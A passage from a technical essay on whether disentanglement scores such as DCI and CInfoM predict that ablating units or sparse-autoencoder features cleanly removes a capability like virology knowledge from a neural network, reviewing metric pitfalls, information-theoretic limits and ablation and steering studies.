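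That ratio is only a rough guide. By their approximation, pure noise scores at least about √(2 ln *m* / *n*), where *m* is the number of units and *n* the number of samples. This gives 0.48 for 10 units and 20 samples, but only 0.05 for 4,096 units and 8,192 samples, which is the same ratio. The 0.83 therefore shows the risk of using small samples, but the figure does not carry over to large models. With 4,096 units and 400 samples, the formula gives about 0.2, which is still enough to make a weak result look meaningful.

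Adding units can inflate the DCI disentanglement score. Joshi and colleagues started with a code in which every unit mixed the factors, then added more mixed units while keeping the factors the same. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many units as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. This matters for language models because their ratio of units to labels is much higher. If the labels were the six categories of WMDP-Bio, a model with 229,376 neurons would have about 38,000 neurons per label.

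MCC was instead too low when Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several units. No unit mixed factors, and the units for each factor together determined it completely. But MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because no single unit tracked its factor closely.

They also tested codes that left factors out. Starting with ten independent factors, they kept perfect units for some and removed the units for the rest. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one unit remained. DCI disentanglement declined steadily as factors disappeared, which is inconsistent with a proof in the paper's appendix concluding that it should approach 1.

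The likely explanation is that the importances can be scaled in two ways. Suppose one unit remains and it tracks one of ten factors. If the importances are raw weights from a linear model, the weights for the nine missing factors are close to 0, so the unit looks perfectly specialised. If the importances for each factor must add up to 1, the unit gets full credit for all ten factors, including the nine it cannot predict, and its score is 0. Anyone who reports DCI should say which scaling they used and include informativeness, which falls under either scaling. Likewise, CInfoM would be 1 here with exact measurements, because it averages over units and has no term for factors that no unit tracks.

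The tests covered InfoMEC but not CInfoM. With 50 samples, InfoM produced no valid number for any of the codes, and Joshi and colleagues consider it unusable below about 100 samples. On mixed codes with correlated factors, InfoM followed DCI disentanglement but gave lower values. The InfoMEC scores rose above 0 for pure noise, even when the number of units was only moderately large relative to the sample size. CInfoM shares InfoM's final steps, so it probably has the same weakness, and its conditioning requires more data.

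### Information that no label covers

None of the scores so far reflect unlabelled content, such as French in a unit that also helps with virology. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) proposes a minimality score that does. It divides the information a unit carries about its best-matching factor by all the information the unit carries about the input.

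Suppose the virology and French unit carries 1 bit about each subject and nothing about the other labelled factors. Its CInfoM is 1, but its minimality is 0.5, which shows that half of the unit's information is unaccounted for but doesn't identify that information. Minimality also works when factors are correlated. The unit that responds only to viruses carries 1 bit in total, all of it about the virus label, so its minimality is 1 however strongly the virus and vaccine labels are correlated.

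Almudévar and Ortega tested disentanglement and completeness scores on artificial codes with four factors of five values each. Only minimality and its counterpart for completeness, which they call sufficiency, behaved correctly in every condition. DCI disentanglement stayed below 1 even for a perfect code with independent factors. Joshi and colleagues obtained a value close to 1 in much the same situation, so implementation details evidently matter.

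Minimality can understate how pure a unit is when the label is yes-or-no. Almudévar and Ortega sort each unit's activity into 20 bins, so a unit that uses all the bins equally carries 4.3 bits of information. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit, so that unit's minimality cannot exceed 0.23. A unit that responded only to virology, and more strongly the more a passage dealt with it, would therefore look impure. The score is more useful for comparing units than for judging one against a fixed threshold.

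### Checks to run before trusting a score

The simplest safeguard is to compute the same score on data that should score low. A researcher can replace the units' activity with random numbers, or keep the activity and shuffle the labels among the examples. Keeping each example's labels together during the shuffle preserves the correlations between factors and the behaviour of the units, and removes only the connection between the factors and the units. If the shuffled data score 0.64, a real score of 0.70 is weak evidence of specialisation. The shuffles also show how large a unit's entries can become by chance, so the researcher can leave out units whose entries are no larger.

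Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that allows only a few of them to be active at a time. Random numbers are too easy a baseline for these features, because even an arbitrary set of patterns can retain much of what the language model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore compares fully trained autoencoders with ones in which part of the network stayed frozen at random values. When a classifier could use five features at a time to recognise a concept, the partly random versions came within 3% to 8% of the trained ones. A high score on such a test may reflect the language model more than the features.

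The sample should have far more examples than there are units, and enough examples of the rarest combination of labels that matters. A million passages help little in separating virology from immunology if only 20 carry one label without the other. To check whether the sample is large enough, one can compute the score on samples of increasing size. If the score is still falling as the sample grows, it is probably partly due to chance. The noise effect in InfoM does not shrink as the sample grows, so the random baseline is still needed.

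It also helps to repeat the whole measurement with different random choices. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a set of standard tests five times on the same sparse autoencoder. One test measures whether ablating the features for a concept harms a probe for that concept more than it harms other probes. With 50 features ablated, the average score was 0.094. Chanin calculated that two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. Even a repeatable score can be wrong. With 500 features ablated, scores on this test fell as the autoencoders received more training.

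Finally, a researcher should use more than one score, so that together they detect different failures. CInfoM or DCI disentanglement can reveal units that mix factors, InfoC or completeness can reveal factors spread over many units, and informativeness can reveal missing factors. Scores with similar names may not be interchangeable. Hsu and colleagues found that an ordinary image-compressing network averaged 0.40 on InfoM and 0.12 on DCI disentanglement across four datasets, although the two scores mostly ranked networks in a similar order. Carbonneau and colleagues scored a code that was perfectly modular but used several units per factor. Some metrics gave it a perfect score and others a lower one, depending on whether they measured modularity or compactness and on the prediction model they used.

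Agreement between scores is most informative when the networks being compared are similar, but it is also hardest to get then. Chanin found that different tests of sparse autoencoders gave broadly similar rankings of four very different ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four variants of a single design, the correlation was only 0.08, so one test's ranking said almost nothing about another's. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model should expect the same difficulty, and a small lead on one score is not a good reason to prefer either version.

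## What a high score implies about ablation, and what it does not

If a score is still high after all these checks, one can work out what it implies about ablation by constructing small networks. The designer of such a network chooses what each unit encodes, and so can calculate both the score and the effect of deleting units. These examples show only what can happen, not how often it happens in trained networks.

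### What a perfect score does imply

The argument from a high score to the effect of deleting units works in one situation, when CInfoM is exactly 1, every combination of the labelled factors occurs in the data, and the factors fully determine every unit's activity. Each unit must then depend on a single factor. If a unit for factor 1 also changed with factor 2, it would carry some information about factor 2 even when all the other factors were known, and its ratio would fall below 1.

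When a developer deletes all the units for factor 1, each remaining unit depends only on other factors. Together, the remaining units contain no more information about factor 1 than those other factors do, which is none if the factors are independent.

The argument holds only if the score is perfect, the factors are independent, and there are labels for everything the units encode. Any of these conditions can fail while the score stays at or near 1. The argument also concerns only information, so it doesn't show whether the network used the deleted units.

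### Small leaks in a good average

Take 100 units and two independent yes-or-no factors. Ninety-nine units each copy one factor. The last unit has four possible values, one for each combination of the factors, so it reveals both completely. Its ratio is 0.5, and the ratio of every other unit is 1. If a share *f* of a network's units are evenly mixed like this one, the average ratio is 1 − *f*/2, and

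CInfoM = (1 − *f*/2 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1 − *f*

If one unit in 100 is mixed, the score is 0.99. But deleting every pure unit for factor 1 removes no information about that factor from the network, because its value can still be computed from the mixed unit.

In this network the developer could delete the mixed unit too, since other units also carry factor 2. That is harder in a language model. A model with 229,376 neurons can score 0.99 on two factors and still have about 2,300 neurons that mix them evenly. With six factors, it can have about 3,800 neurons that each mix two of them, because the rescaling then penalises such neurons less.

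Information about a factor can also leak into many units in amounts too small for any single unit to look mixed. Suppose each of 1,000 units copies factor 2 exactly and contains a noisy copy of factor 1 that is right 55.9% of the time, with errors independent across units. Each unit carries 1 bit about factor 2 and only 0.01 bits about factor 1, which gives a score of 0.98. A developer removing factor 1 would keep all of these units as factor 2 units, but a majority vote among their noisy copies would recover factor 1 more than 99.9% of the time.

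### Leaks through correlated factors

The virus and vaccine labels from the earlier example agree on 90% of passages. If every unit copies one label or the other, CInfoM is 1. But after a developer deletes the virus units, an observer can still guess the virus label from the vaccine units with 90% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The vaccine units carry 0.531 bits of information about the virus label, and conditioning discounts this information.

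Discounting information that comes from a correlation makes sense for describing what a unit encodes, but it is a mistake for predicting what survives ablation, because later layers can use the correlation as well as an observer can. The right measure for that prediction is the plain mutual information between the virus label and all the kept units together.

A better choice of units would not solve the problem. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure of a concept *A* as editing a representation *X* into *Z* so that *I*(*Z*; *A*) = 0. It proves that *Z* can then retain at most *H*(*X* | *A*) bits about *X*. The virus and vaccine labels together hold 1.469 bits, and perfect erasure of the virus label leaves at most 0.469. A unit that records only whether the two labels agree reaches this limit, but by itself it carries no information about either label.

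The developer must therefore either accept some leakage or damage what the model knows about vaccines. Accepting the leakage may be reasonable, because a model trained on filtered data that recognised passages about vaccines would allow the same guess about viruses. Compared with that model, the leakage need not count as a failed deletion.

### Information that only a combination of units carries

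Two units can together determine a factor even though neither alone carries any information about it. Let *s* be the factor to delete, and let *r* be an unrelated property present in half the inputs. The expression *r* XOR *s* equals 1 when exactly one of *r* and *s* is 1.

| *s* | *r* | *r* XOR *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether *s* is 0 or 1, *r* and *r* XOR *s* are each 1 half the time, so neither alone helps an observer guess *s*. But an observer who sees both knows *s*, because it is 0 exactly when they match. Information theorists call this effect synergy, and *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) explains it with the same example.

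Suppose a network has four units and two independent labelled factors, *s* and *t*. The first unit copies *s*, the second copies *t*, the third records both *t* and *r*, and the fourth records both *t* and *r* XOR *s*. If *r* has no label, the third and fourth units look like pure units for *t*, and CInfoM is 1. After a developer deletes the first unit, the network can still recover *s* exactly from the third and fourth. Adding *r* to the label list lowers the original network's score to 0.56, because the fourth unit reveals *s* when *r* is known.

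Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, attribute this weakness to examining units only separately or in pairs. In their example, one group of units follows the factors separately, and a second group jointly holds the same information in blends, each of which may reveal little about any one factor. Their score, UniBound, is the information the best unit carries about a factor minus what all the other units jointly carry about it. For the four-unit network, UniBound is 0.

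UniBound comes closer to measuring what matters for deletion, but it can be too strict. It is also 0 when a network has two pure copies of every factor, even though a developer could delete both copies of the unwanted one. The success of deletion depends on how much the remaining units jointly reveal about the unwanted factor, however many units the developer had to remove.

### Effects of a missing label

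A missing label can also hide mixing, as in the earlier example of virology and French. Suppose 50 units carry factor 1, another 50 carry factor 2, and only the first 50 also carry French, which is independent of both factors. CInfoM is 1 without a label for French and 0.625 with one. In both cases, deleting the units that carry factor 1 also removes French.

The opposite error can occur when the missing factor is correlated with the labelled ones. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track its displacement from three objects as it moved through a series of rooms. The objects' positions were correlated, but each neuron encoded only one object. When an analysis left out one object, the neurons for that object appeared to mix the other two. A developer who made this mistake could delete neurons that seemed to encode an unwanted factor and lose an unrelated ability.

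### Units that nothing reads

CInfoM depends on the units' activity and the labels, but not on the weights connecting the units to later layers. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has a score of 1, and its output relies on the units for factor 1. A copy with those units' outgoing weights set to zero has the same hidden activity, and therefore the same score. Deleting the factor 1 units changes the original network's output but not the copy's.

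This would matter less if networks generally used whatever their units encode. Across six linguistic properties, *Amnesic Probing* found no reliable relation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much word prediction worsened when that property was removed. With only six properties, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments and found the same overall pattern.

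### A low score with a clean deletion

A low score does not rule out a clean deletion. Take 100 units and three independent factors. Ten units copy factor 1, and the other 90 mix factors 2 and 3 evenly. The average ratio is (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.5) / 100, or 0.55, so

CInfoM = (0.55 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.325

Deleting the ten pure units removes factor 1 and leaves the other two intact. The mixing that lowers the score involves only factors the developer wants to keep. A more extreme network has ten factors, one pure unit for factor 1, and 99 units that mix the other nine evenly. It scores 0.02, but deleting the pure unit still removes factor 1 and leaves the other nine intact.

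The network that scored 0.99 therefore fails a test that one scoring 0.02 passes. No threshold on the overall score can separate good candidates for deletion from bad ones, because the score averages over every unit and the developer is asking about one factor. Checking the individual entries for that factor among the units the developer plans to keep would be more useful. This would reveal the single mixed unit in the first network, but not a leak through correlated factors or a joint code that involves an unlabelled property.

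### A condition that would be enough

A guarantee has to cover all the kept units together. Call a set of units a cut if every path from the network's input to its output passes through at least one of them. Let *K* be the joint activity of the units in a cut after the deletion, and let *Y* be the output. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, states that

*I*(*Y*; *s*) ≤ *I*(*K*; *s*)

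If *K* carries no information about *s*, then neither does the output. In that case, the activity in the cut follows the same pattern whether *s* is 0 or 1, and so does anything that later layers compute from it. The inequality also limits the effect of partial leaks. If the kept units carry 0.531 bits about viruses, the output carries at most 0.531 bits about them.

This condition rules out mixed units, thin leaks, correlated factors and joint codes, because each would make *I*(*K*; *s*) greater than zero. It does not guarantee that other abilities survive the ablation, so those need a separate test.

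But the condition is much stricter than successful deletion requires. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last position of a standard transformer. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and random starting weights, and covers the model both before and after training. In billions of comparisons on six language models, no two prompts produced the same state.

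If the state determines the prompt, it also determines every property of the prompt, including whether it is about virology. This is also true of a model trained on filtered data, so the usual standard for successful deletion would fail the condition too. The proof does not show that every ablated model must fail, because it covers the full state rather than a subset of units and excludes deliberately engineered weights.

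### Information that a network can use

The condition is strict because mutual information includes everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original text but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. They define usable information by how much the data improve the predictions of a restricted class of models, such as linear classifiers.

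Usable information is closer to what people mean by a capability, since a data-filtered model can represent a virology question perfectly and still be unable to work out the answer. It is also easier to estimate. But it does not obey the data processing inequality, because computation can create usable information, as decryption does. So even if a probe cannot read a factor from the kept units, later layers may turn it into a form they can use.

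*LEACE* (2023) shows how large this gap can be. It introduces a method that edits a layer's activity so that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess, and proves that this happens exactly when the average activity is the same for every value of the concept. The pair *r* and *r* XOR *s* meets this requirement without editing, since both average 0.5 whether *s* is 0 or 1. A linear probe trained on the pair would do no better than chance at predicting *s*, but two neurons in the next layer could compute *s* exactly, one active when the first value is larger and the other when the second is.

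*LEACE* removes a concept from a whole network by applying its method to each layer in turn. *Amnesic Probing* suggests why one layer is not enough. In one experiment, it edited one of a language model's first seven layers to remove everything a linear probe could use to identify parts of speech. Probes on later layers still recovered most of this information, losing only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

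### Why a transformer is hard to cut

In a plain feedforward network, each layer reads only the one before it, so every layer is a cut that all information from the input must pass through to reach the output. Skip connections carry activity past one or more layers, which lets information bypass them. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (Lee and Bajić, 2021) measured this in an image network with skip connections from early layers to late ones. Early in training, information about the input rose at the layers where the connections rejoined the main path. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the layers before those points were no longer complete cuts.

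A transformer has skip connections around every layer, which form a shared channel that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input word) and everything earlier layers added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Ablating virology neurons in layer 20 does not affect what layer 5 added. Even if a developer ablated every neuron and attention head, the embedding would still reach the output, and the model could make crude predictions from the current word.

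Attention heads create further paths by copying information from one position in the text to another. Checking the activity at the word "virus" is not enough if a head has already copied the word's content to the end of the sentence. A complete cut must include the residual stream at every position. For a model with 4,096 numbers per position and a text of 1,000 tokens, that is about 4 million numbers. Xu and colleagues note that standard estimators of mutual information do not scale to large numbers of variables, so nobody can check the condition directly at this size. In practice, researchers can only test whether particular probes or retrained layers recover the factor.

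### Why the guarantee ends with retraining

Even if a developer could establish the condition, it would apply only to the network as it stood. Retraining the layers after the cut would not affect it, because they would still receive activity that carries no information about the factor. Retraining the kept units, or anything before them, changes that activity, so the condition may no longer hold.

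A single training step can make a unit carry information it did not carry before. Suppose a network outputs the activity of one unit, *w* × *s*, where *w* is a weight and *s* is 0 or 1. When *w* is 0, the activity carries no information about *s*. An attacker then trains the output to match *s* by reducing the squared error. For an example with *s* = 1, the slope of the error with respect to *w* is −2, so one training step at a learning rate of 0.05 raises *w* to 0.1. The activity is now 0.1 when *s* is 1 and 0 when *s* is 0, so *s* can be read from it exactly.

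Even a proof that the kept units currently carry no information about *s* would not show that the capability would take much training to restore. The input still contains *s*, and the data processing inequality does not limit how quickly those units can learn to pass it on.

### How training data decides whether units mix

A network's units may each represent a single factor on one dataset but mix several factors on another. Dorrell and colleagues worked out when this happens in simple networks that have non-negative activity and are trained with penalties on high activity and large weights.

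Suppose two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1 and average 0. A pure neuron, which copies one factor, needs a constant of 1 added to its activity to keep it from going negative. The penalty on activity grows with the square of this constant, so two pure neurons have a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A mixed neuron, which adds the factors together, needs a constant large enough to offset the lowest sum in the data. If both factors are sometimes −1 at once, the constant is 2 and the penalty is 4, so pure neurons have the lower penalty. If that never happens and the lowest sum is −1.2, the penalty is only 1.44, so mixing has the lower penalty. The other activity penalties are the same either way.

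The full theorem also implies that units will be pure whenever all the extreme combinations of the factors occur, however strongly the factors are correlated. In one test, removing a single data point turned a pure code into a mixed one. Very rare combinations may not be enough to keep the units pure, however. When one of four combinations made up just 1% of the data and training put less weight on accuracy, the network became less accurate on that combination and mixed the factors.

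This result makes the leak through correlated factors a practical concern. The virus and vaccine labels still occur in all four combinations, so the theory predicts pure units, and CInfoM would not detect the leak.

A disentanglement score also may not carry over to a network trained on different data. Suppose a developer measures a high score on a small model whose training data included virology papers that contained little other biology. If a larger model's data lack such papers, its units may mix virology with other biology. Further training on a narrower set of texts could have the same effect on the original model.

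It is unclear how far the theory applies to language models. Without the penalties on activity and weights, small networks mixed even independent factors. Standard language models have only rough counterparts to these penalties, such as weight decay, which discourages large weights.

A score can also change when only the data change. Imagine a unit that copies factor 1 and also responds to factor 2, but only when factor 2 exceeds 1. The unit is pure on data where factor 2 never exceeds 1, but mixed on data where factor 2 reaches 2. A developer who scored the units on textbook passages would therefore need to score them again on the questions and conversations that the released model will receive.

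## What happened when researchers intervened on selective units

Researchers first used image classifiers to test whether trained networks behave like the constructed ones. They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image, ablated the unit, and recorded how much worse the network performed.

### Average accuracy and accuracy on one class

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured this preference with an index adapted from neuroscience:

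selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

Here *μ*max is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and *μ*rest is its average activity on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on pictures of dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured the increase in the network's error across all classes combined. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed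 none. The results were similar when they replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, the quantity on which CInfoM is based.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that an average over all classes hides the damage to individual classes. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene and contained a unit that responded to beds. Ablating that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

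In the same layer, more than half of the units each caused a loss of over 10 points on at least one class when ablated. More selective units tended to cause a larger maximum loss on a single class. For overall accuracy, Zhou and colleagues found the same thing as Morcos and colleagues. The two studies don't conflict, since their main results measured different outcomes. Zhou and colleagues' focus on individual classes is closer to what a developer wants from a deletion, which is a large loss on one subject and little elsewhere.

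However, Zhou and colleagues recorded the greatest loss in *any* class, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that this was sometimes not the class the unit preferred. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would suffer most when they ablated a unit. A classifier given the unit's selectivity for every class was right 38% of the time on networks it had not seen. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so selectivity helps predict the effect of ablation, but a developer who relied on it would misidentify the worst-affected class more often than not.

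The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy is also partly due to chance, because each class had only 200 test images and some class will always do a little worse. When Zhou and colleagues ablated random mixtures of units to check this, accuracy on individual classes dropped less than when they ablated real units, so chance alone does not explain the result.

Zhou and colleagues then took each class and repeatedly ablated whichever unit reduced accuracy on that class the most. Ablating five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and ablating ten lowered it by more than 40, while ablating random units made almost no difference. A class can evidently depend on a small number of units. But they chose those units for their effect on accuracy, not for their selectivity.

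### Ablating many units together

Ablating units one at a time can be misleading if several of them perform the same function, because the remaining units still perform it. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore ranked neurons by how informative they were about the class and ablated more and more of them in that order. They tested small networks trained on images of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects, and averaged each result over at least 35 networks.

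When researchers ranked all the neurons of a digit network together, ablating the least informative ones first did more harm than ablating neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, ablating more informative neurons generally did more harm. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two neurons in the first layer carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits about the class, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points. Two neurons in the second layer carry 0.6 and 0.7 bits, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more informative neuron in each layer matters more, even though informative neurons matter less when the layers are combined.

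Neurons in the first layer detect general patterns, such as strokes. Individually they carry little information about the class, but every later neuron depends on them. If neurons across the whole network are ranked by class information and the lowest are ablated first, the first-layer neurons are the first to go. Amjad and colleagues conclude that such measures should not be compared across layers. Even within layers, the relation between these measures and the effect of ablation was less clear in networks that used an older type of neuron or batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training.

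In a CIFAR-10 network studied by Amjad and colleagues, the fourth hidden layer had 500 neurons, and about 100 of the most informative were enough for full accuracy. Yet the researchers had to ablate about 250 before the network lost its ability to classify. A developer who deleted only the 100 sufficient neurons would have left part of the ability in place.

Larger networks show a similar difference between layers. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Ablating the most selective units first reduced overall accuracy less than ablating units at random in the network's early and middle parts, but more in its last part.

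Ranadive and colleagues traced this back to the start of training. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell over the next few passes in every part of the network except the last. Preventing selectivity at the start made the finished networks less accurate, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They interpret the selective units that remain in the early and middle parts of a finished network as remnants of a strategy the network mostly no longer uses. If they are right, a unit can be highly selective because of a role it had early in training and no longer has. A score computed from the finished network's activity could not distinguish such a unit from one still in use.

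### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation can show whether a trained network relies on a selective unit, but not whether it needed to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index. Reducing selectivity made one image classifier more than 2% more accurate. Another lost only about 2% in accuracy when they cut its selectivity to about a twentieth of the usual level. They also checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units into combinations of units, and found that most of it had disappeared.

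A network can therefore recognise a class without having any unit dedicated to it. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results, since a network that does develop a bed unit may well depend on it. But it counts against training for high selectivity so that later deletions remove only the intended capability. When Leavitt and Morcos increased selectivity, accuracy fell significantly in every network they tried.

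Another approach is to divide neurons into groups and penalise connections between them, so that most of the weights lie inside the groups, a property called clusterability. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability lowers accuracy and does not lead the groups to take on meaningful roles. The paper's own method instead makes groups of neurons compete for each input. The groups then came to respond to particular classes, with accuracy close to normal. This result concerns when the groups were active and leaves open what would happen if someone deleted one.

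### Lesions that removed an ability

In some networks, a few units carry a whole ability. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) studied 20 Italian recurrent language models, an older design that reads text one word at a time and updates a running summary. The models had to get a word's grammatical gender right when the sentence also contained a noun of the other gender. After the researchers ablated 3 of the 1,300 units, average accuracy fell to 56% in one version of the task and 52% in the other, close to the 50% expected from guessing. As in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the researchers chose these units by their effect when ablated, so the result does not show that a selectivity score would have found them.

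Other studies chose units by what they encoded. Amjad and colleagues describe work by Dalvi and colleagues, who trained a classifier to read linguistic properties from the neurons of language and translation models, then ranked the neurons by their weight in the classifier. Ablating the highest-ranked neurons harmed the labelling of words by part of speech and meaning more than ablating the same share of low-ranked ones. This is favourable evidence, although the models were not trained to label words.

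AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) applied to current language models a brain-imaging test that neuroscientists use to locate language-selective areas of the human brain. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), ablating the subset of units identified by the test significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks. Because the test selects units by how they respond, this result comes closer than the Italian experiment to showing that selectivity predicts the effect of ablation.

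*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes that reading. AlKhamissi and colleagues set the units to zero, which can itself disrupt later layers. The selected units may also have included outlier neurons, which have unusually large activations. Zeroing those would damage almost anything the model does, even if they had no special role in language.

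Comparing the result with the ablation of random units would not settle this, because a random set would contain few outliers. Random sets are also a weak baseline. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating random units inside the attention and feedforward parts of a model consistently lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Li and Subramani used a harder test, comparing the chosen units with units chosen in the same way for other tasks.

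Some researchers group neurons before lesioning them. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) divides networks into clusters and uses lesions, among other tests, to check whether each cluster has a distinct function. The clusters tended to correspond to specialised functions. The paper recommends the method for screening a network for signs of specialisation, which is a more modest use than certifying that a capability has been removed.

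### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work uses the features of a sparse autoencoder as its units instead. The autoencoder takes the activity *x* at one layer of a language model, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and converts it into a longer list of feature activities *f*. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

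*f* = ReLU(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b*, while the language model stays fixed. It reduces both the difference between *x* and the rebuilt version *x̂* and the total activity of the features. Reducing total activity makes the autoencoder describe each input with few active features. A variant called Top-K enforces this directly by setting all but the *K* most active features to zero.

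Each feature has its own column in *W*dec, which is a direction in the layer's activity. A feature with activity 3 contributes three times its direction to the rebuilt activity. Researchers ablate the feature by subtracting that contribution. They can also steer with it by adding more of the direction, which should make the model's output express the feature's concept more strongly.

The autoencoder never reconstructs *x* perfectly. Researchers usually add the missing part back when they intervene, so that any change in the output comes from the feature they altered. This is a problem for deletion, because ablating features leaves any information in the missing part intact. Some of the autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues trained on a two-billion-parameter model accounted for only about 78% of the variation in activity, and the other 22% belonged to no feature.

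### Four concepts in two language models

Mueller and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether disentangled features have separate effects. They used a grammar to generate labelled sentences. Each sentence had a voice (active or passive), a tense (past or present), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a subject area (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

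Mueller and colleagues fed these sentences to two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the models' activity and varied how often positive sentiment and science occurred together in the training sentences. They also trained probes, which learn from the labels, as a standard for how well a method could do.

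All the autoencoders scored highly on DCI disentanglement, meaning most features helped predict only one of the four concepts. Simple classifiers could also recover every concept almost perfectly from the features. The models' original neurons did less well. But completeness was low, because each concept was spread over many features. When Mueller and colleagues limited how many features a probe could use, its performance generally levelled off at around ten. With the ordinary ReLU autoencoders, it had not levelled off even at 50.

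Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering would be selective. If steering a feature failed, they expected it to change the feature's own concept too little, because the feature represented only part of that concept, rather than to change other concepts.

To test this, they took the feature whose activity correlated best with a concept value, such as "science", and set it to five times the highest activity they had seen in training. Probes on the model's final layer measured how much every concept value changed. They expressed the changes in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Their selectivity score is a ratio:

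steering selectivity = change in the target value / total change in all values of the other concepts

The numerator and denominator both measure the size of a change regardless of its direction. This selectivity is unrelated to the index for image classifiers. It has no upper limit, because the denominator would be zero for a feature that changed only its target.

| Type of autoencoder | Correlation between science and positive sentiment in training | Average selectivity, Pythia-70M | Average selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
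|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Shift (trained on differences between pairs of sentences) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Shift (trained on differences between pairs of sentences) | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the off-target changes add up to four times the change on target. This total is large partly because it covers many values. Suppose steering the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2, and the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment change by 8 in total. The ratio is 0.25, but the seven values change by an average of 1.1 each, a little over half as much as science. Some changes also count twice, since a shift from past to present tense lowers one value and raises the other. If every value changed as much as the target, the ratio would be between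 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the concept. The features therefore did favour their own concepts, as Mueller and colleagues also found, but the interventions were far from clean, with side effects about half the size of the intended effect.

Results varied widely between features. The best feature in the table's experiments reached 1.29, so some concepts had fairly clean controls even when the average was poor.

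Every type of autoencoder scored highly for disentanglement, yet their average selectivity differed by a factor of more than three, so a developer could not have used the score to choose between them. The table does not show what caused the differences. Sparsity may be one cause, since about half of the ReLU features were active on a typical input, compared with fewer than 3% of the Top-K features. Another possible cause is that the shift autoencoders read the model's last layer, while the others read a middle one.

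The high scores may be partly an artefact. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement can rise simply because a code has more units per factor. An autoencoder has more features than the layer has neurons, so some of its advantage over the original neurons could have come from their number. If so, the gap between the scores and the steering results is due partly to an unreliable score and partly to the difference between encoding a concept and controlling it.

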